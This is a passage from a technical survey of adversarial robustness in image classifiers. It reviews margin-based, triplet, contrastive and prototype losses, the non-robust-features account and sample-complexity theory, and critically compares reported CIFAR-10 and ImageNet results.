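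The step count is also a crude measure of distance. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that it depends heavily on the path PGD takes. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) based the weights on class probabilities instead. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) returned to distances in input space and measured how fast the decision boundary moves relative to each image during training. Ordinary adversarial training moves the boundary towards some images that already have small margins. The paper's method, DyART, prioritises increasing those margins and made such movements less common. In one comparison, DyART was more robust than both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training at every perturbation budget tested, but less accurate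 on unaltered images.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares two losses that add an input-margin term to the ordinary classification loss. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) uses margins in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. The method ranks perturbed images by margin and concentrates training on those with the smallest margins, using a contrastive term that keeps each image close to its perturbed version and away from similar images of other classes.

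## The view that margins must be learned on perturbed inputs: triplet, contrastive and class-centre terms

A contrastive term compares images with one another, whereas cross-entropy compares each image only with the last layer's weight vectors. This matters in adversarial training because a perturbed image can have a low cross-entropy while its features lie closer to another class than to its own.

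In the same two-dimensional feature space, with weight vectors (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for dog, suppose an unaltered cat picture has features at (5, 0) and PGD moves them to (1.5, 0). The logit gap is still 3, so the loss on the perturbed picture is only 0.049 and training hardly changes the network. But the perturbed cat's features are now closer to those of a dog picture at (−1, 0), which are 2.5 away, than to those of the unaltered cat, which are 3.5 away. A somewhat stronger attack could push the cat across the boundary.

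Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this pattern in real networks. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images and plotted the feature vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours mostly stay together. In an ordinary network, attacked images of trucks that were misclassified as birds lay in the middle of the real birds. PGD training separated some of them from the birds, but most still lay inside the bird cluster. The plots are only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts larger distances.

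### Triplet loss with a perturbed anchor

Mao and colleagues' remedy, triplet loss adversarial training (TLA), adds a term computed on three images. The anchor and the positive belong to the same class, and the negative belongs to a different one. With feature vectors $z_a$, $z_p$ and $z_n$, the triplet loss is

$$L_{\text{trip}}=\max\{0,\;D(z_a,z_p)-D(z_a,z_n)+\alpha\},\qquad D(u,v)=1-\frac{|u^\top v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

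The triplet loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin $\alpha$. The distance $D$ depends only on the angle between two feature vectors.

In ordinary metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, all three images are unaltered. If $D$ were a Euclidean distance between the images themselves, a margin on unaltered images would already guarantee some robustness. A perturbation of length $r$ changes each of the two distances by at most $r$, so an attacker would have to move the anchor by at least half the difference between them to make the negative the closer of the two. In feature space the same argument limits only changes to the features, not to the image. Mao and colleagues therefore perturb the anchor and leave the positive and the negative unaltered:

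$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(x_a')+\lambda_1 L_{\text{trip}}(z_a',z_p,z_n)+\lambda_2\big(\|z_a'\|+\|z_p\|+\|z_n\|\big).$$

Here $x_a'$ is the perturbed anchor and $z_a'$ is its feature vector. The last term keeps the feature vectors short. PGD makes the perturbation by raising the cross-entropy alone, because including the triplet term in the attack would slow training. Perturbing only one image in three also saves computation.

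The term affects training only if the negative is close enough to the anchor. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the perturbed anchor's cosine with the positive is 0.6, which is a distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.4. A randomly chosen negative might have a cosine of 0.2, a distance of 0.8. The loss is then zero, so this triplet doesn't change the model's weights. A negative with a cosine of 0.7 is only 0.3 away, which gives a loss of 0.2. Searching the whole training set for the nearest negative would take too long, and extremely hard negatives can slow convergence, so the method uses the nearest image of another class within a small random batch.

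### How much the triplet term helped

For their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Mao and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the same wide ResNet as Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracies in per cent. MIM is PGD with momentum.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 steps, 20 random starts | MIM, 40 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 | 45.16 | 46.97 |
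| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 | 45.97 | 47.59 |
| Triplet, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 | 49.63 | 49.66 |
| Triplet, perturbed positive instead of anchor | 86.19 | 49.70 | 49.15 | 49.29 | 49.64 |
| Triplet, full method | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 | 50.09 | 50.69 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.12 percentage points is the method's advantage over logit pairing under MIM. In the text, Mao and colleagues attribute this figure to PGD with 20 random starts, but their table gives 4.05 for that attack. Perturbing the anchor worked slightly better than perturbing the positive, and they suggest this is because the anchor appears in both distances and the perturbed image tends to lie near the boundary.

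The effect of hard negatives is less clear. Random negatives gave almost as much robustness as the full method under most attacks, but they had almost no advantage over PGD training against an attack with 20 random starts. Their accuracy on unaltered images was also five points lower than the full method's. In another test, Mao and colleagues varied the number of candidate negatives from 250 to 2,000. Accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed between 50.2% and 51.2% without a clear trend, although they interpreted the results as peaking at 500 to 1,000 candidates. Each training step took 1.8 seconds with a random negative, 3.6 seconds with 1,000 candidates and 6.0 seconds with 2,000.

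The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a ResNet-50 gained at most 0.84 points over the better baseline at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 40.9%, compared with 44.8% after PGD training. A smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 35.38% under 20-step PGD, against 35.32% with logit pairing. On MNIST, with LeNet and a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts rose from 94.9% to 96.8%.

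Mao and colleagues also measured the pattern they had seen in the plots. For images that the attack had moved into a wrong class, they divided the average feature distance to real members of that class by the average distance among those real members. A ratio of 1 means the attacked images are, on average, as close to the real members as those members are to each other. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the triplet term raised the ratio from 1.31 to 1.85. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it rose only from 1.05 to 1.09, and on Tiny ImageNet it stayed at 0.99. The plot for the triplet method, which shows the attacked trucks at the edge of the bird cluster, therefore makes the separation on CIFAR-10 look larger than it was.

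Retrieval gives better evidence that the features improved. In one example, the nearest neighbours of an attacked picture of a plane were trucks after PGD training but other planes after triplet training. When Mao and colleagues classified attacked CIFAR-10 images by the classes of their 50 nearest neighbours, accuracy was 47.5% with features from PGD training and 51.7% with those from triplet training. This test doesn't use the last layer, so the last layer can't be the source of the gain.

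None of their attacks targeted the triplet term. AutoAttack appeared only in 2020, when Croce and Hein used it to re-evaluate this network.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) returned to using an unaltered anchor with a perturbed positive. It added a second triplet term to counter the kind of change that Jacobsen and colleagues studied, which is plainly visible but leaves the prediction the same.

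### The supervised contrastive loss

A triplet contains only one negative, whereas the supervised contrastive loss compares the anchor with every other image in the batch. Let $s_{ia}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $a$. If $P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$ and $A(i)$ contains all the images compared with it, the loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{a\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}{\sum_{b\in A(i)}e^{s_{ib}/\tau}} .$$

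The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images.

Suppose that $\tau=0.1$, and that a cat picture has a similarity of 0.9 to another cat, 0.7 to a dog and 0.2 to a ship. Dividing by the temperature gives 9, 7 and 2, and the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{7}+e^{2}}\approx0.13 .$$

If an attack lowers the similarity to the other cat to 0.7 and raises the similarity to the dog to 0.8, the loss rises to about 1.32. The gradient then gives the dog about 400 times as much weight as the ship. The loss therefore concentrates on hard negatives without a separate search for them, if the batch contains any.

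The contrastive loss is softmax cross-entropy with the features of other images in place of the class weight vectors. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as a scale of 10 in hypersphere embedding, and the gradient shrinks in the same way when the similarity gap widens. With several positives, the loss cannot fall to zero, because the denominator for each positive also includes the others. If 50 positives are equally similar to the anchor and all the negatives are far away, the loss is still $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

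Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, combined this loss with a second contrastive term that requires a fixed margin. They reported better accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 under FGSM, but that single-step attack is too weak to establish robustness.

### Where adversarial positives come from

Adversarial versions of contrastive loss add perturbed images to the comparison. With labels, the positives for a cat picture can include its own perturbed version and all the other cats in the batch, both unaltered and perturbed. The negatives are unaltered and perturbed images from other classes. Hotegni and Peitz (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, combine such a loss, using several positives, with a term for the cosine similarity between unaltered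 and perturbed features. They report that their method outperformed other defences that leave the network's design unchanged.

Without labels, a contrastive loss can only treat different versions of the same picture as positives, so it pushes two cats apart as if they belonged to different classes. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) traces the lower robustness of networks trained this way to this effect, which spreads out each class and narrows the margins between classes. The networks were still less robust than supervised ones when both used equivalent image augmentations and training schedules. Removing negatives that probably belonged to the anchor's class made two existing adversarial contrastive methods, RoCL and ACL, considerably more robust. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also found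 that adding labels to contrastive learning improved robustness.

Even a perturbed version of the same image can be a poor positive. According to *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023), Yu and colleagues found that pulling clean and perturbed images together can blur the identities of individual images, and they used asymmetric methods to correct this. Bui and colleagues chose positives and negatives using both the true labels and the network's predictions.

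The attack can also use the contrastive loss, searching for the perturbation that moves an image's features away from those of its positives. This requires no label. Many methods first train the network with this attack and then fit a new last layer on unaltered images only. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) uses the term "robustness inheritance" when the final classifier is robust even though its last layer was trained without perturbed images. This is plausible if the attack can hardly move the features, because a linear layer then receives nearly the same input before and after the attack.

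### The cost in batch size and computation

Each anchor needs enough positives and hard negatives, which favours large batches. A batch of 512 images plus one perturbed version of each has 1,024 images and about 524,000 pairs. Comparing all the pairs takes little computation. With 128-dimensional features, it takes about 67 million multiplications, fewer than a ResNet-18 performs on one CIFAR-10 image. The heavier demands are generating the perturbed images and keeping so many images in memory during training. Xu and colleagues, whom *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* also cites, addressed the very long running times of adversarial contrastive learning by training on a selected subset of the data.

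*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* uses a memory queue of features from earlier batches to avoid the need for very large batches. The queue gives each class equal space. For each anchor, the method retrieves the $k$ most similar stored features from other classes. It searches with shortened feature vectors and computes the loss on the full ones. For a batch of $M$ images, the number of comparisons falls from the order of $M^2$ to $Mk$.

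The method also reuses each image's previous perturbation as the starting point for the next attack. If that perturbation no longer works well, the method computes one gradient and tries two or three step sizes along it, each of which needs only a forward pass. Training was 1.4 times as fast as with ordinary multi-step PGD, and average robust accuracy was about 0.2 points lower on all four datasets.

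### C-LEAD

Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, use two adversarial positives for each picture, one from PGD and one from the Carlini–Wagner attack. They average the contrastive losses of the two pairs, with a temperature of 0.1 and a batch size of 512. Other images serve as negatives whatever their class. After this stage they freeze the network and train only a new last layer to classify. These are the reported CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, before and after the method:

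| Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.38% → 25.78% | 12.60% → 31.27% | 9.80% → 21.55% |
| ResNet-34 | 19.70% → 53.23% | 14.29% → 61.01% | 17.62% → 58.66% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.47% → 55.28% | 15.59% → 68.67% | 16.40% → 59.85% |

The attacks were almost certainly too weak. PGD takes more steps than FGSM with the same budget, so it should find more errors, but the ResNet-50's accuracy was 13 points higher under PGD. Ghosh and colleagues consider FGSM harder because the network was not trained on it. That would not explain why PGD missed errors that FGSM found in a single step. PGD also left the ordinary networks with 13% to 16% accuracy, whereas it reduced the accuracy of Mao and colleagues' ordinary network to zero.

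The results at larger budgets support the same conclusion. The ResNet-34's accuracy under PGD fell only from 61.0% to 58.6% when the budget rose from 0.03 to 0.08. In tests by Ding and colleagues, a PGD-trained network lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Ghosh and colleagues don't report the number of PGD steps or the step size, and they didn't run AutoAttack or an attack on the contrastive loss. They compare their ResNet-50 with published figures for other defences, several of which used smaller networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

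They attribute ResNet-18's weak result to its limited capacity. But ordinary adversarial training gives a ResNet-18 about 53% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so limited capacity alone probably doesn't explain the result.

### Contrastive loss for distilled datasets

The controls in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* are more informative, although its tests train networks on only a few synthetic images per class. ROME, an earlier method for robust distillation, matches the average features of unaltered and perturbed images in each class. Matching averages does not push individual images away from the closest images in other classes, so *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* replaces this term with the supervised contrastive loss.

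With ten synthetic images per class on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 29.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.0% for ROME. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 48% for both. The attack budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, so these results are much weaker than they look beside results at the usual budget. With fifty images per class, another distillation method, D⁴M, was more accurate on unaltered images (69.8% against 64.7%) but less accurate under PGD (23.1% against 27.0%).

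An ablation tests the contrastive loss separately from the ranking of perturbed images by margin. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged over all attacks was 24.8% with neither component, 26.0% with the contrastive loss alone, 26.7% with the ranking alone and 28.4% with both. The contrastive loss alone added between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points across four datasets, so most of the full method's gain depended on training on the images with the smallest margins first. The main results cover five standard attacks, none of which targets the contrastive loss. The paper also lists AutoAttack but gives its details in an appendix.

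### Class-centre terms and Adv-DPNP

Comparing images with one centre per class avoids the need for large batches. Agarwal and colleagues had already added center loss to adversarial training, with mixed results. A more elaborate method from 2025, Adversarially trained Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP), uses each centre, or prototype, both as a target for the features and as the class's weight vector in the last layer. An image's positive prototype is its own class's prototype, and a class's negative prototype is the nearest prototype of any other class.

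For $N$ images $x_i$ with perturbed versions $x_i'$, the loss is

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{neg}}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\Big[L_{\text{pos}}(x_i)+L_{\text{pos}}(x_i')+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

The term $L_{\text{pos}}$ classifies an image and pulls its features towards the positive prototype. The KL term is the TRADES penalty on changes in the predicted probabilities. For $K$ classes, the remaining term pushes each prototype $c_j$ away from its negative prototype $c_j^{\text{neg}}$:

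$$L_{\text{neg}}=-\frac1K\sum_{j}\sum_m\sqrt{\big|c_{j,m}-c^{\text{neg}}_{j,m}\big|},$$

where $m$ runs over the feature dimensions. The square root makes the push strongest along dimensions in which the two prototypes nearly coincide. The prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues could fall without limit as the centres moved apart, but Adv-DPNP resets every prototype to a length of 40 at the start of each pass through the data.

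The two kinds of image train different parts of the network. Unaltered images update both the prototypes and the layers that produce the features. Perturbed images update only those layers, while the prototypes stay fixed, so that an attack cannot drag a class centre towards the wrong class. (The published algorithm also lists the KL term among the prototype updates, although this term depends on the perturbed image too.)

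The table shows accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-18 trained and tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.78 | 52.75 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 29.17 | 24.98 |
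| With hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 50.77 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 29.35 | 25.73 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 53.18 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 30.17 | 25.06 |
| MART | 79.60 | 51.94 | 48.18 | 53.64 | 29.46 | 25.61 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 53.68 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 30.80 | 25.39 |

Under AutoAttack, Adv-DPNP beats TRADES by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but trails both MART and hypersphere embedding on CIFAR-100. On unaltered images, it beats TRADES by more, 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The developers tuned their loss weights for each dataset but used published settings for the other methods, which may account for part of these differences. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they report higher accuracy on unaltered images than other defences and comparable or better robustness.

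They also ran an adaptive attack, PGD on the full Adv-DPNP loss, which lowered accuracy only from 53.7% to 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.80% to 30.74% on CIFAR-100. PGD on the cross-entropy for 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 52.5%. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, though AutoAttack still caused errors on another three per cent of the images.

Adv-DPNP changed the geometry of the features far more than it changed robustness. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between two of its prototypes was 94.5°, close to the 96.4° given by the best possible arrangement of ten centres. With TRADES, the smallest angle between two class weight vectors was 74.1°. Adv-DPNP also made the classes more compact under attack. Its ratio of within-class to between-class scatter on attacked images was 0.084, compared with 0.161 after PGD training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only one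 point higher. On unaltered images, the ordinary network had the most compact classes, with a ratio of 0.029. Under attack, its ratio rose to 0.597 and it misclassified every image.

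## The view that the data and the learned function, not the loss, cause the fragility

A network can form compact classes on unaltered images by using patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Some researchers think the root cause of the fragility is that training images contain such patterns and a network trained only for accuracy will use them, whatever its loss function, because they help to predict the class.

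### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, not only for the outputs of the penultimate layer. Take two classes, $y=\pm1$, and scale $f$ to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

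$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative.

Suppose the shape of the ears indicates the correct class in 90% of images and a faint texture does so in 95%, with independent errors. If a linear classifier receives each clue as +1 or −1, the weights that minimise cross-entropy are about 2.20 for the ears and 2.94 for the texture. With squared error, they are about 0.32 and 0.67. Both losses give the texture more weight, so both classifiers follow it when the clues disagree and are 95% accurate. An attacker who can reverse the texture but not the ears reduces the accuracy of either classifier to zero. A classifier that used only the ears would still be 90% accurate. Adversarial training would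 produce that classifier, because the texture always indicates the wrong class in the perturbed images.

### Training on relabelled images

To show that real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the label:

1. Train a network on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
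3. Use 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to the target class. On CIFAR-10 the Euclidean budget was 0.5. Spread evenly, that would change each pixel value by about 2.3/255.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

In the CIFAR-10 list, deer follows cat and dog follows deer, so under the next-class rule the new network trains on cat pictures labeled "deer" and deer pictures labeled "dog". If it learned from what people see, it would classify an unaltered deer as a dog. It can classify the deer correctly only by using the faint patterns that PGD added to the cat pictures.

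| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, and 118 of the 203 are dogs.

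The 43.7% is stronger evidence than the 63.3%. With random targets, the perturbation may also add slight visible traces of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that obtained a small amount of accuracy from such traces. With the next-class rule, the visible patterns are paired with the wrong class throughout training, so they should lower accuracy on the test images.

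The result also helps to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often mislead networks with a different design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the kinds that learned most from these images. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups that initially doubted the findings later replicated and extended them.

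Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and links them to sharpness in the loss landscape, meaning that the loss rises steeply nearby. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flatter regions, gave some protection against the bugs specifically. Part of the fragility may therefore come from how the network is trained, even when the data and the loss stay the same.

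### Changing the data and keeping the training method

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same feature vector. They gave the altered image the training image's label, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. This network reached 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 21.9% under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. When an ordinary network supplied the feature vectors instead, the new network had no robustness at that budget.

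This is direct evidence against blaming the loss alone, because only the images changed. But the robustness was modest, and the images encoded what another network had learned from adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that such "robust" datasets still contain non-robust features.

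### A test on biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues applied the relabelling test to five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. They perturbed only the training images that the first network classified correctly, using random target classes, 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255 per pixel value. Because some classes are much more common than others, they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies.

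The networks that learned only from relabelled images did better than chance on all five collections. Their accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides (PathMNIST), where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where chance is 50%. Mouton and colleagues did not use the next-class rule, so visible traces of the target class may have contributed to these results.

They then used TRADES to train networks that should rely mainly on robust patterns. They tested the networks on unaltered images, on images attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255, and on images with ordinary disturbances such as blur, noise and contrast changes. The table gives balanced accuracies for tissue slides and for retinal scans (OctMNIST).

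| Images | Training | Unaltered | Ordinary disturbances | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| Tissue slides | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| Retinal scans | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

The fragile patterns evidently improve accuracy on images like those in the training set, but often cause errors when image quality changes. Chest X-rays were an exception, since TRADES did not give the best accuracy on disturbed X-rays. The general pattern held when Mouton and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255. However, all the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the disturbances were artificial. The study extends the finding of Ilyas and colleagues beyond ordinary photographs, but neither group varied the loss while keeping everything else fixed.

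### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, put the difficulty in the number of training images. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g .$$

Here $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$, and $g$ is random noise with a standard deviation of one in each coordinate.

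When $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a single coordinate of $x$ indicates the correct class only 58% of the time. But a classifier can combine the weak evidence from all 10,000 coordinates. If $w=yx$ for one labelled example, classifying new inputs by the sign of $w^\top x$ gives fewer than one mistake in ten thousand.

The classifier is still easy to attack. On average, the score $w^\top x$ lies about 10,000 from the decision boundary. An attacker who may change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and this sum is about 40,700 because $w$ consists mostly of noise. A change of 0.25 per coordinate is therefore enough to change the predicted class of a typical input. If we average 100 examples, the noise in $w$ falls from 5 to 0.5, the sum falls to about 10,100, and the attacker needs a change of almost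 1 per coordinate.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that for a moderate $\varepsilon$, averaging on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust classifier. They also prove that no method can manage with many fewer. If

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant $c$, the expected robust error is nearly one half, no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the best available estimate of $\theta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. The attacker can subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, and given what the examples reveal, the two classes then look the same. The theorem covers every rule that turns examples into a classifier, so it covers every loss.

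Photographs may not behave like the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues give a counterexample in which every input value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust classification. In their experiments, a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

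Their evidence for a shortage of data on CIFAR-10 is that an adversarially trained wide ResNet classified every training image correctly under PGD attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Too few examples can prevent robustness from carrying over to new images. They do not explain why ordinary networks fail on attacked training images, as the cross-entropy network of Nar and colleagues did, or why those images lay so close to the decision boundary.

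Pang and colleagues drew the opposite practical lesson from the theorem, which was to pack the existing features more densely instead of adding images. This cannot work in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound also applies to the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. Their idea is more plausible in the model with values of $\pm1$, where a suitable transformation, rounding, does replace extra data. But rounding helps because it maps an input and all its perturbed versions to the same point, while a loss on unaltered images only trains the network to bring different images of the same class together.

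### Fragility in the learned function

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more patterns than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps do little harm when only a few patterns occur together, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 99 patterns each overlap a target pattern by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 changes the network's reading of the target by about 0.5.

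They tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 input values into 20 units and reconstruct them. Sparser inputs led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability to attack. The networks were trained with squared error and had no softmax, so this kind of fragility does not depend on cross-entropy. However, reconstructing numbers is a much simpler task than classifying photographs.

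For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the evidence is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active components, worked better on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network and do not claim that it is the only cause of the fragility. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that a network can lower its adversarial loss by dropping non-robust features, because these flip under attack and interfere with other features.

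Gorton and Lewis also offer another reading of the relabelling experiment. PGD may activate overlapping combinations of useful patterns, which a new network could learn from the perturbed images. The fragility would then come from how networks store the patterns rather than from the patterns themselves.

### Does the loss choose among the patterns?

Even Nar and colleagues do not blame poor margins on cross-entropy alone. They expect other well-known losses that act on one image at a time to fail too. They also doubt that the usual penalties on large weights would help, because in practice these do not stop the weight matrices of deep networks from growing.

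Researchers who blame the loss can reply that the data only supply the patterns, while the loss determines which ones the network uses. CIFAR-10 must contain robust patterns as well as fragile ones, because adversarial training has reached 70.9% robust accuracy on it. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a network can have a low cross-entropy without using most of the evidence for a class. On this view, the data and the loss together cause the fragility, and a better loss could still make the network rely more on robust patterns.

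Li and colleagues provide some support. They extracted non-robust features from supervised networks and trained other networks on them with three objectives that use no labels: contrastive learning, filling in masked parts of an image, and removing noise. To measure how useful the features were, they fitted a linear classifier to each trained network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after the same kind of training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across supervised training and these three objectives was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training but 0.074 with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s.

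So the training objective affects which fragile patterns a network uses. But besides changing the loss formula, Li and colleagues removed the labels and, in some cases, altered the inputs. The networks trained without labels were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, even when their training images came from an adversarially trained network.

Adversarial training can keep cross-entropy and change only the inputs, so its success also supports the case for joint causes less than it seems to. On unaltered images, the Max-Mahalanobis center loss is zero when a feature vector lies exactly on its class centre, whether the network relied on a fragile texture or the shape of the ears to place it there. Such a loss could favour the ears only indirectly, for instance if gradient descent found the more robust pattern more easily.

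Researchers could test this by varying the loss in the last step of the relabelling experiment. They would train identical networks on the same next-class images, some with cross-entropy and some with another loss, and then show them unaltered deer. The label "deer" would mean that a network had relied on the fragile pattern, and "dog" that it had relied on the visible one. If the new loss favoured sturdier patterns, networks trained with it should label the deer "dog" more often, while a similar network trained with the same loss on the original images should remain as accurate as before. The perturbations would have to come from networks trained with each loss in turn, because a new loss might lead to different fragile patterns. Similar proportions of "deer" and "dog" under every loss would favour the data account.

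## Does a large gap between features mean a large gap between inputs?

A loss on unaltered images can push the features of different classes apart, but an attacker changes pixels rather than features. How much this separation protects the network depends on how much the layers up to the penultimate one amplify a small change to the image.

### Dividing the margin by the stretch

The Lipschitz constant of the feature map $Z$ is the smallest number $\mathrm{Lip}_Z$ for which

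$$\|Z(x+\delta)-Z(x)\|_2\le \mathrm{Lip}_Z\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every image and every change. To alter the predicted class, an attacker has to move the feature vector across the decision boundary, which is at least the feature margin away. Every successful $\delta$ therefore satisfies $m_{\text{feature}}\le\mathrm{Lip}_Z\|\delta\|_2$, and so

$$m_{\text{input}}\ge\frac{m_{\text{feature}}}{\mathrm{Lip}_Z}.$$

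The bound for logits has an extra factor. If the vector of logits moves a distance $r$, the gap between two of them changes most when one falls by $r/\sqrt2$ and the other rises by the same amount. The gap then changes by $\sqrt2\,r$. With $\mathrm{Lip}_h$ as the Lipschitz constant of the logits,

$$m_{\text{input}}\ge\frac{m_{\text{logit}}}{\sqrt2\,\mathrm{Lip}_h}.$$

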